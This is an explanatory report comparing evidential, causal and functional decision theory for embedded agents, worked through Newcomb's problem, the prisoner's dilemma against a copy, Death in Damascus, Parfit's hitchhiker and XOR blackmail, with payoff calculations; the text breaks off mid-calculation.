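# Decision theory for embedded agents: functional decision theory and policy choice in infra-Bayesian physicalism

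## Newcomb's problem, embedded agents and two standard decision theories

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear one. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already studied the agent and guessed its choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she guessed that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of her past guesses were right. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

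Newcomb's problem remains of interest because part of the agent's surroundings depends on what the agent would choose, without being caused by the act itself. This report covers two proposals for agents in that position. Under functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of the function it computes. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical framework in which an agent locates itself in the world by working out where its own program runs. Both are easier to follow after an explanation of the two older theories, evidential and causal decision theory.

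### How the two theories value an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell an agent to maximise expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and take the act with the highest total. They differ over which probability to use. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world that the act does not causally affect (here, whether the opaque box is full), and *u*(*s*, *a*) for the value of what the agent then gets. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set the two rules side by side, and for a problem as simple as Newcomb's they come down to this:

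EDT: V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*s*, *a*)

CDT: V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) · *u*(*s*, *a*)

An evidential agent uses P(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given that the agent takes the act. It therefore treats its own act as evidence about the world and picks the act that would be the best news. A causal agent uses P(*s*), the probability of the state without conditioning on the act. It doesn't revise its beliefs about what is in the box based on its act, because nothing it does now can put money in or take money out.

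| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the evidential agent takes one box, that box is 99% likely to be full, so the agent values the act at 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If it takes both, the same box is 99% likely to be empty, so it values the act at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 and therefore takes one box.

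The causal agent starts with some probability *p* that the box is full, and uses the same *p* for both acts. One box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Both boxes are worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Whatever *p* is, the second figure is larger by $1,000, and the causal agent takes both boxes. (A functional agent takes one, though its reasoning differs from the evidential agent's.)

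The predictor need only be slightly better than chance for the puzzle to arise. Suppose she is right with probability *q*, whichever act the agent takes. An evidential agent then values one box at *q* × $1,000,000 and both boxes at *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000. The two values are equal when *q* = 0.5005. Above that the evidential agent takes one box, and below it takes both. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, the evidential agent values one box at $510,000 and both at $491,000. The causal agent takes both boxes at every level of accuracy. Everitt and his co-authors use similar reasoning to argue that problems with Newcomb's structure are fairly common where the stakes are high enough, and give the example of an employer guessing whether an employee will prove trustworthy.

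### The case for each answer

The argument for taking both boxes relies on dominance. The opaque box is already full or empty, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. An agent that cannot affect which case it is in should take the act that does better in both cases.

The argument for taking one box is that agents who do so nearly always leave with a million, while agents who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Everyone can see this in advance, so, the argument goes, an agent that wants money should make the choice that predictably goes with having more of it.

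The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sharpens the dominance argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing from her and so, on this argument, should take both. The same chapter answers the argument from wealth by pointing out that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by upgrading. Lewis (1981) argues in *Why Aincha Rich* that there was no million for the two-boxer to have by the time he chose, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational.

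Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor does not care how an agent reasons. She pays for a predicted act, so any agent can get the money by predictably taking one box. This describes the set-up fairly but does not fully answer Lewis, who can accept it and still ask what an agent facing a full box gains by leaving $1,000 behind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes her guess, while denying that taking one box is itself rational. This narrows the dispute to whether the advantage of having that disposition makes the act rational once the prediction has been made. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31%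 toward one, with most of the rest choosing neither.

### Agents outside and inside their world

Most formal models of choice describe a Cartesian agent, which is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from the buttons he presses to the pixels he sees. It is small enough for him to hold in his head, and because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. The paper's second character, Emmy, is an embedded agent. She lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and several things that Alexei takes for granted do not hold for her.

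Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store an exact model of it, because the model would have to include Emmy and the model in her head. The best-known theory of a Cartesian agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Unlike Emmy, AIXI is larger than the worlds it considers. They are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them could include AIXI as a part.

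A world much larger than Emmy may also contain a copy of her, or something that models her well enough to predict her. Neither would be unusual for a computer program, and a predictor might just read the program's source code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI systems built from the same base model are likely to behave similarly in similar situations, so one system's choice is evidence about another's.

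Nothing in the world marks where Emmy ends, either. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should reason as though it controlled both itself and a second robot that runs the same program and has had the same experiences. They leave the question open, since the answer depends on how one draws the boundary around the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer and the agent as one of the computations it simulates, which is a particularly literal version of embeddedness. In this model, "the agent" refers to a program, which might be running in more than one place.

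For a Cartesian agent, the theorist writes down a function that takes an act and returns the probabilities of the outcomes, and the agent picks the act with the best average outcome. Everitt and his co-authors point out that Newcomb's problem does not come with such a function. The contents of the predictor's box are correlated with the act but not caused by it, and it is unclear from the story whether the function should include that correlation. EDT supplies the function by conditioning on the act, and CDT does so by cutting the link between the act and its causes. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that predicts its own actions along with the rest of the world will end up reasoning evidentially. Yudkowsky and Soares think both standard theories are wrong.

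### Acts and policies

So far the agent has been choosing an act, a single thing to do now. It could instead choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history it might observe. In Newcomb's problem as stated the difference is idle, because the agent sees nothing beforehand that bears on the choice. (Make both boxes transparent and it matters a good deal.)

Demski and Garrabrant give a card game in which the two differ. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob's penalties are set so that he does best by stating his true belief. He cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she plays.

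Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so showing looks like the best act. But if her policy is to show Low cards and hide High ones, Bob will know that any hidden card is High. He will say 1, and she will lose a dollar. That policy costs her an average of 50 cents over the two draws. If she hides every card, Bob can't tell which card she has, so he says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. The two remaining policies, showing every card and showing only High ones, also cost her an average of 50 cents. The best policy is therefore to hide every card, even though Alice could avoid losing 25 cents on a Low card by showing it.

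Updateless choice means evaluating whole policies before any observation and then sticking to the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of functional decision theory ranks policies, although the equations in their paper rank acts. The distinction also arises in EDT. Everitt and his co-authors found two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices, depending on whether the agent treats only its next action or its whole future policy as evidence, whereas CDT extends in only one way.

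One reasonable argument against ranking policies at all comes from a common view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the rule of maximising utility applies only to options an agent can adopt at will. An agent cannot carry out a whole series of choices at will, because it makes each choice when its time comes. The series is rational if each choice in it is rational. On this view Alice, playing once and holding a Low card, should show it. Demski and Garrabrant worry instead that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the later self might meet. An agent smaller than its world cannot always do this, because it will sometimes have to consider possibilities that never occurred to it before.

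### Four tests for a choice of policy

This report proposes the four tests below for whether a theory gives an embedded agent a coherent choice of policy. No one who works on either theory has endorsed them, and a theory might fail one and still be worth having.

Every policy should get a definite value, but this is not trivial. An agent that knows its own program may be certain that it will not take some act. The evidential formula then conditions on an event of probability zero, which means dividing by zero. There is another difficulty if a predictor announces her prediction to an agent whose policy is to do the opposite. No announcement can be accurate, so the situation cannot arise as described, and it is unclear what value the policy should get.

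A best policy should exist, and the agent's own program should be able to carry it out. Even when every policy has a definite value, there may be no best one. For example, if an agent gets 1 − 1/*n* for waiting *n* days, waiting longer is always better. A best policy is also of little use to an agent that cannot compute it. This is a problem with using AIXI, which is uncomputable, as a model of an agent that has to fit inside a computable world.

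The plan should stay best as observations arrive. Alice's plan fails this requirement if she ranks policies before the draw but chooses her action afterwards, because she will plan to hide a Low card and then want to show it. Everitt and his co-authors call this time inconsistency and attribute it to bad planning by an agent that wrongly anticipates its own later actions. An updateless agent avoids it by not ranking its options again after the draw. Much of the criticism of functional decision theory concerns whether this solves the problem or ignores it.

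Finally, the preferences that the theory permits should be ones that an agent could reasonably have. Without this test, the other three are too easy to pass. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes passes them, because each of its policies has a definite value, every policy it can run is optimal, and no observation will give it a reason to change its plan. A theory could also pass them with a less extreme restriction, by forbidding only the preferences that would make it fail, and it would then matter a great deal which preferences it forbade.

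## How functional decision theory evaluates a choice

Whether functional decision theory (FDT) passes these four tests depends on what an agent calculates when it follows the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a procedure that matches a causal agent's except for two changes, which account for nearly everything distinctive about FDT.

### The procedure

The agent starts with a probability distribution, a graph and an observation *x*. The distribution covers every variable the agent has beliefs about, including its own act and the money it will end up with. The graph has a node for each variable, and its arrows show which variables depend on which.

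A causal agent starts the same way, but all the arrows in its graph stand for causation. To evaluate an act *a*, it uses an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(Act = *a*). It sets the node for its act to *a*, follows the arrows leading out of that node, and recalculates only the variables they reach.

An FDT agent's graph also has nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions. One node might stand for 6288 + 1048, and a sensible agent would give 7336 nearly all the probability there. Another stands for the output of the agent's own decision function when its inputs are the agent's current model and the observation *x*. Call this node F(*x*). The agent then proceeds as follows:

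1. Pick one of the available acts, *a*, and set F(*x*) to *a*.
2. Follow the arrows out of F(*x*) and recalculate every variable they reach, whether it describes the agent's own body, a predictor's guess or a copy of the agent in another room.
3. Leave all other variables as they were, and work out the expected value of the outcome.
4. Repeat this for each of the other acts, then carry out the act with the highest value.

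The agent doesn't need to know F(*x*) beforehand, just as someone can write "let *n* be the number of primes below a million" without having counted them. The model contains a variable whose name refers to the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this self-reference is harmless, because the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

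Write E[*u* | …] for the expected value of the outcome, given whatever follows the bar. Each theory has the agent choose the act *a* that makes one of these quantities as large as possible:

EDT: E[*u* | Obs = *x*, Act = *a*]

CDT: E[*u* | Obs = *x*, do(Act = *a*)]

FDT: E[*u* | do(F(*x*) = *a*)]

The evidential agent conditions on its act, while the causal agent intervenes on its act with Pearl's do-operator. The FDT agent applies the same operator to the function that produces the act. Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize this in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." If everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it, all three agents choose the same act.

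FDT also changes how the agent uses its observation. Evidential and causal agents condition on *x*, and so discard every possibility in which they would have seen something else. An FDT agent uses *x* only to determine which node to set; had it seen *y*, it would have set F(*y*). It keeps the possibilities in which it never sees *x* in the calculation.

An agent that never conditions on what it sees can still act as if it had learned from it. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which introduced one of FDT's two direct ancestors, shows this with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it wants the best average score for accuracy over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Suppose the first ball is red. What the agent says next affects its score only in the orders that begin with red.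 The other orders add the same amount to the value of every answer, so they don't affect which is best. The best answer is therefore 4/9, the same as for an agent that had updated. Not updating changes an agent's behaviour only if its output on *x* affects the outcome in situations where it doesn't see *x*, which normally requires a predictor or a copy of the agent.

### Subjunctive dependence

The evaluation now depends on which arrows lead out of F(*x*). Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind these arrows subjunctive dependence, and they explain it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be almost certain that the other shows it too. The calculators may differ in design, and neither influences the other. Their displays match because both subjunctively depend on the same function, which each calculator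 is computing. A fault in one calculator, such as one caused by a stray cosmic ray, would weaken the connection without removing it.

Two calculators at opposite ends of the universe would agree as reliably as two on Earth, which share much of their history, even if their makers had discovered arithmetic independently. Causal dependence is a special case of this wider relation, subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different had the display been different.

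An FDT agent does not treat a mere correlation between two things as a sign that one depends on the other. Suppose that the calculator in Paris is pink and that, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so the agent draws no arrow between the colours, however strongly they correlate. If a gene made people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer, the correlation would not be a coincidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat it in the same way because nothing involved in the disease works out what the agent will decide.

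These examples are easier than the general case. To suppose that its function had a different output, the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding the graph's arrows, so they take the graph as given. The results below hold only if the graph is right.

### Newcomb's problem

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to the agent's act and to the prediction. The prediction also depends on whether the predictor makes a mistake, which happens with probability 0.01. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box. If the agent sets F to "one box", the box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000. If it sets F to "both boxes", the box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. Without the arrow from F to the prediction, the chance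 of a full box would be the same for both settings, and the agent would take both boxes, as a causal agent does.

These figures are the same as the evidential agent's, but one difference is that an FDT agent's beliefs about its own act don't matter. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, the agent avoids dividing by zero by leaving out any act it is certain it won't take. So if it is certain that it will take both boxes, it takes both, which confirms its belief. An FDT agent can set F to an output that it is sure will not occur. Given a graph, every available act therefore gets a definite value, which the first test requires and the evidential formula cannot guarantee.

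A natural objection is that an FDT agent can follow this reasoning too. It knows that it takes one box, so it is 99% sure that the opaque box is full, and it seems that it should take the other $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that when the agent considers taking both boxes, it has to suppose that its function has a different output. An accurate prediction of that function would change too, so in the situation the agent imagines, the opaque box is probably empty. The agent reasons this way without believing that its choice sends a signal back in time.

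This is also their answer to the dominance argument, which compares the two acts while holding the contents of the box fixed. They liken that comparison to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that each theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, so dominance cannot be a neutral way to choose between theories. That seems right, but it also means that it is no evidence for FDT that its agents never take an option FDT counts as dominated.

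### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent whose opponent is a psychological twin. The two reason in the same way from the same considerations, and they choose in separate rooms with no means of communicating. The agent's winnings are as follows:

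| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the contents of the box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal agent defects for the same reason it takes both boxes. Its copy reasons identically and also defects, so each leaves with $1,000.

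In an FDT agent's graph, a single node F has arrows to both players' acts. Setting F to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, and the agent wins $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, and the agent wins $1,000. No setting of F leads to the other two outcomes in the table, so the agent never considers them. It cooperates, even though it cares only about its own winnings.

This argument for cooperating requires the opponent to compute the same function on the same input. If the opponent were tossing a coin, there would be no arrow from F to the opponent's act, and the agent would defect for the extra $1,000. If the opponent is a copy that has observed *y* where the agent observed *x*, its act depends on F(*y*), and setting F(*x*) need not affect it. For an opponent that runs merely similar code, Soares and Levinstein say that FDT needs an account of how similar two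 algorithms have to be, which nobody has yet supplied.

### An act or a policy?

The formula above ranks acts rather than whole policies, a distinction that can matter when a copy of the agent has made a different observation. The agent sets only the node F(*x*), and the probabilities it assigns to its outputs on other observations stay the same. But the agent does not condition on *x*, so it values each act as it would have before the observation. The formula therefore resembles a rule for choosing policies and often gives the same answer as one.

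In the card game from the previous section, Alice did best by hiding every card but was tempted to show a Low one. Suppose she draws a Low card and applies the formula as written. Let *r* be the probability she assigns to having hidden the card if it had been High. Showing Low cards costs her an average of 50 cents over the two possible draws, whatever she does with High ones. Hiding them costs an average of 50 − 25*r* cents. She therefore hides the Low card, unless she is certain that she would have shown a High one (*r* = 0), in which case she is indifferent. Alice can reach this choice without ranking whole policies, so long as she doesn't condition on the draw.

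That isn't always enough. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared, gives an example in which an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays the chosen amount only if the two choices match. Suppose the coin lands heads, and let *r* now be the agent's probability that it would have chosen $20 on tails. Asking for $20 is worth 20*r* dollars and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − *r*). An agent that ranks acts will ask for $10 whenever *r* is below one third. An agent that ranks policies will always ask for $20, because that policy is worth $20 and no other is worth more than $10.

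Dai noticed this kind of failure in his original updateless theory and revised the theory. McAllister (2011) describes both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In the original, the agent receives an input and calculates the expected utility of each possible output for that input. In the revision, the agent calculates the expected utility of each complete mapping from inputs to outputs. It can do this before any input arrives, and then only has to look up the output that the best mapping assigns to the input it receives.

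In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent likewise chooses a whole policy as the output of its function and then applies the policy to what it has observed. They set that version aside for simplicity and say that, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in problems with several agents. The coin example has one agent and a simulation of it, so "several agents" would have to include an agent's own copies. The published formula optimises an act, valued without conditioning on the observation, so only the preferred version is a theory of policy choice in the sense that the four tests require. The agent does not choose which algorithm to have in either version. Soares and Levinstein say that the recommendation is always an action, even though the agent reaches it by considering changes to its algorithm's output.

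### Where the theory came from

Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. They presented it at a workshop in 2017 and published a later version in the *Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

Dai posted the updateless proposal on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, but did not yet use that name. Yudkowsky had been discussing his own unpublished theory there, and Dai tried to combine ideas from the forum into an alternative. Dai imagines an agent that knows its own source code, S, and has received an input, X. The agent asks what would follow from each output S might return on X. Any program that runs S on X would receive that output, and a program that runs different but logically equivalent code would be affected in the same way.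 The agent can treat the physical universe as another such program, with S running inside it. To estimate the consequences, the agent uses what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but the proposal does not specify how it works.

Yudkowsky responded later that month with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives the full account. It adds correlated computations to the causal networks that causal agents use and represents the agent as one of these computations. The resulting theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but its agent still conditions on its observations.

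FDT takes its graph from timeless decision theory and its rule against conditioning on observations from updateless decision theory. According to Soares, quoted on LessWrong, Dai does not endorse FDT's focus on causal-style graphs and would rather condition on the statement that a program gives a certain output. On this point, updateless decision theory is closer to evidential than to causal decision theory. Dai's approach would require a good theory of probabilities for logical statements, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they lack.

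Soares and Levinstein also credit David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn with related ideas. Gauthier's essay *Assure and Threaten* (1994) is about when it is rational to honour an assurance or carry out a threat. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham looks at agents who do badly only because they cannot bind themselves to a plan. He argues against decision theorists who hold that this does not count against the rule those agents follow. He proposes, roughly, that an agent should act on the plan that would have ranked highest given its initial beliefs. This is very close to updateless choice, but it does not mention algorithms or copies.

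### One-boxing from inside causal decision theory

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) defends one-boxing without giving up causal decision theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers sounded self-pitying when they blamed the predictor for rewarding irrationality.

Spohn's argument depends on separating an act from the decision that causes it, a mental state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention. The usual causal graph for Newcomb's problem has a node for the act but none for the decision. The philosopher Ellery Eells had already added one. He supposed that some unknown factor influenced both the decision and the prediction, and argued that an agent aware of its own state of mind would learn nothing more about the prediction from its act, and so should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause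 of the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box then helps to fill the opaque box by ordinary causation, so an agent that follows causal decision theory should decide to take one box.

Spohn finds this most convincing in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that will make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether they drink. If the decision comes before midnight, it causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money is worth a few hours of illness. In Newcomb's problem, though, the agent seems to decide only when standing in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this sounds strange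 and may be the weak part of his account.

FDT does not require the agent to decide before the prediction is made. A function's output on a given input is the same whether or not anyone has computed it yet, and Soares and Levinstein note that a prediction could depend on that output even if the predictor made it before the agent was born. FDT does not require a causal link either. When two copies choose in separate rooms, neither copy's decision causes the other's, so the graph that Spohn uses for Newcomb's problem gives them no reason to cooperate, while FDT does. However, Spohn can say that every arrow in his full graph is an ordinary causal one. Pearl has worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for the arrows that lead out of F.

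## What the three theories recommend, case by case

Functional and evidential agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, so we need the cases below to tell whether FDT's recommendations ever differ from EDT's. In each case, dollars represent everything the agent cares about, including its life, and the FDT agent starts with the correct graph.

### The smoking lesion

In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, an agent is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking doesn't cause cancer in her world, but the two are correlated because of an arterial lesion. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

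As in Newcomb's problem, the payoffs are $1,000,000, here for surviving, and an extra $1,000, here for smoking. If all smokers have the lesion and no one else does, an evidential agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. A causal agent smokes because she considers her chance of cancer the same either way, which makes smoking better by $1,000.

An FDT agent smokes too, though her graph is more complicated. The lesion changes her preferences, and an agent with different preferences runs a different decision function, so the graph needs one node for the function of someone who likes smoking and another for the function of someone who slightly dislikes it. The lesion determines which function controls her body. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion. Setting the smoking-lover's function to "smoke" rather than "refrain" leaves *p* unchanged and raises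 the expected value by *p* × $1,000.

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky answered them in his 2010 paper on timeless decision theory by imagining a causal agent who can commit herself in advance. She would commit to taking one box, because doing so before the prediction causes the predictor to fill that box. She would not commit to giving up smoking, because that would not lower her risk of cancer. The two problems therefore differ even by a causal agent's standards.

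Defenders of EDT deny that an evidential agent would refrain from smoking. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and the agent can presumably notice her own desires. Once she has noticed a craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the noticeable "tickle" of desire. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, smoking adds 1 unit of value and cancer takes away 10. An agent who treats her act as evidence values smoking at −7 and refraining at −2. If she has already allowed for her craving, the chance of cancer is the same for both acts, and smoking is better by 1.

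The tickle defence is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) sets the condition that nothing the participant knows, including a first inclination towards one box, should change how accurate they take the prediction to be, given their choice. A lesion that works through a craving the agent can feel would break this condition.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept the defence. They add that a population of evidential agents would contain no smokers, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The problem works only if the agent lives among people who decide differently from her and doesn't know that they do. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

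Their cosmic ray problem shows the same thing without relying on hidden desires. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, so an evidential agent values it at −$900. She takes the $1, which confirms her belief. Causal and functional agents ignore the correlation and take the $100.

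FDT has its own difficulty with lesions. The usual story leaves out how the lesion affects the act, so it does not determine what an FDT agent would do. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, describes an agent deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Missing is worth −30, hitting 10 and holding fire 0. Soares and Levinstein point out that the FDT formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a lesion cannot change it. The lesion must bypass the formula, perhaps by making some people shoot or hold fire automatically. If so, when the formula does control the act, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and the agent shoots. Soares and Levinstein accept that the right answer may change if the details are filled in differently.

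### Death in Damascus

A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, who is a perfect predictor, wrote down yesterday the city where they would meet, and he can't change the entry. The man values his life at $1,000 and will keep it only if he and Death are in different cities. Gibbard and Harper introduced this problem, and the dollar figures are Soares and Levinstein's.

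Let *s* be the probability the man gives to staying, which must also be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. If he is a causal agent, he holds Death's location fixed while comparing his acts:

Stay: 1,000 × (1 − *s*)

Flee: 1,000 × *s* − 1

If he is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so he should flee. But once he expects to flee, Death is probably in Aleppo, and he should stay. The two values are equal only when *s* = 0.5005. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius both hold that a rational agent's beliefs should settle there. Joyce then permits either act, while Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells the man only what to believe. If he chooses by a mental coin with these odds, nearly half the time he pays a dollar to flee and dies in Aleppo.

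Evidential and functional agents both stay. Death will be wherever the man is, so staying is worth nothing and fleeing is worth −$1.

The stakes are higher than a dollar in a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, and the man can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If he uses the coin to choose his city, he has a 50% chance of living. The coin is worth $499 under all three theories. Evidential and functional agents buy it, because they are sure to die without it. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, so he always values at least one city at $500 or more and declines the coin. Soares and Levinstein direct this argument at Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT and accept that an agent following another version might buy the coin.

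Another case is designed so that every standard version of causal decision theory does badly. The man can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he gets a conversation with the gods that he values at $1,501, so dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1. For any fixed location of Death, both cities are better than Olympus. A causal agent therefore never climbs, and he dies in one of the cities with nothing. Evidential and functional agents climb, meet Death at the top and come out $500 ahead.

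### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem

CDT and EDT both do badly in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive, and his predictions are 99% accurate. He can't make her pay. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

Once a causal agent is in the city, she has nothing to gain by paying, so she doesn't. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she had lost $1,000. The driver can predict this, so he leaves agents of both kinds in the desert 99% of the time, for an average loss of $990,000.

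An FDT agent doesn't condition on having arrived. If she sets her output in the city to "pay", her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If she sets it to "refuse", her expected loss is $990,000. She therefore pays. Topper considers a driver who is right only 70% of the time in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). Paying then costs $300,700 on average and refusing costs $700,000. With these stakes, an FDT agent will pay any driver who is right more than about half the time.

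Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure, except that both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Causal and evidential agents who see two full boxes compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. The predictor expects this, so they rarely see the million.

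An FDT agent facing the same two boxes works out what each output would be worth over everything she might have seen. If she leaves the $1,000 when both boxes are full, and takes it when the other box is empty, she can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If she always takes both boxes, she can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She therefore leaves the $1,000, although she can see the million in front of her. She gets $10 more on average than in the original problem, because she can now see when the predictor has wrongly left the box empty and take the $1,000. But an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since information that a rational agent is free to ignore shouldn't make her worse off.

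They also note that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that death in the desert may be more vivid than an empty box, or that cheating a rescuer feels wrong. But someone who is confident that taking both boxes is right could conclude that the reason to pay the driver is moral and has nothing to do with getting the best outcome for oneself.

### XOR blackmail

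An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also works out what the agent would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

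The letter explains this rule. (In logic, XOR means "one or the other, but not both".) The agent receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

An evidential agent pays, because she conditions on having the letter. Given the letter, paying implies that there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing implies that there are termites and she loses $1,000,000.

For an FDT agent, the output on receiving the letter affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. Let *p* be the chance of termites before any letter comes.

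| | Termites (probability *p*) | No termites (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

The expected losses are:

Paying: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

Refusing: *p* × $1,000,000

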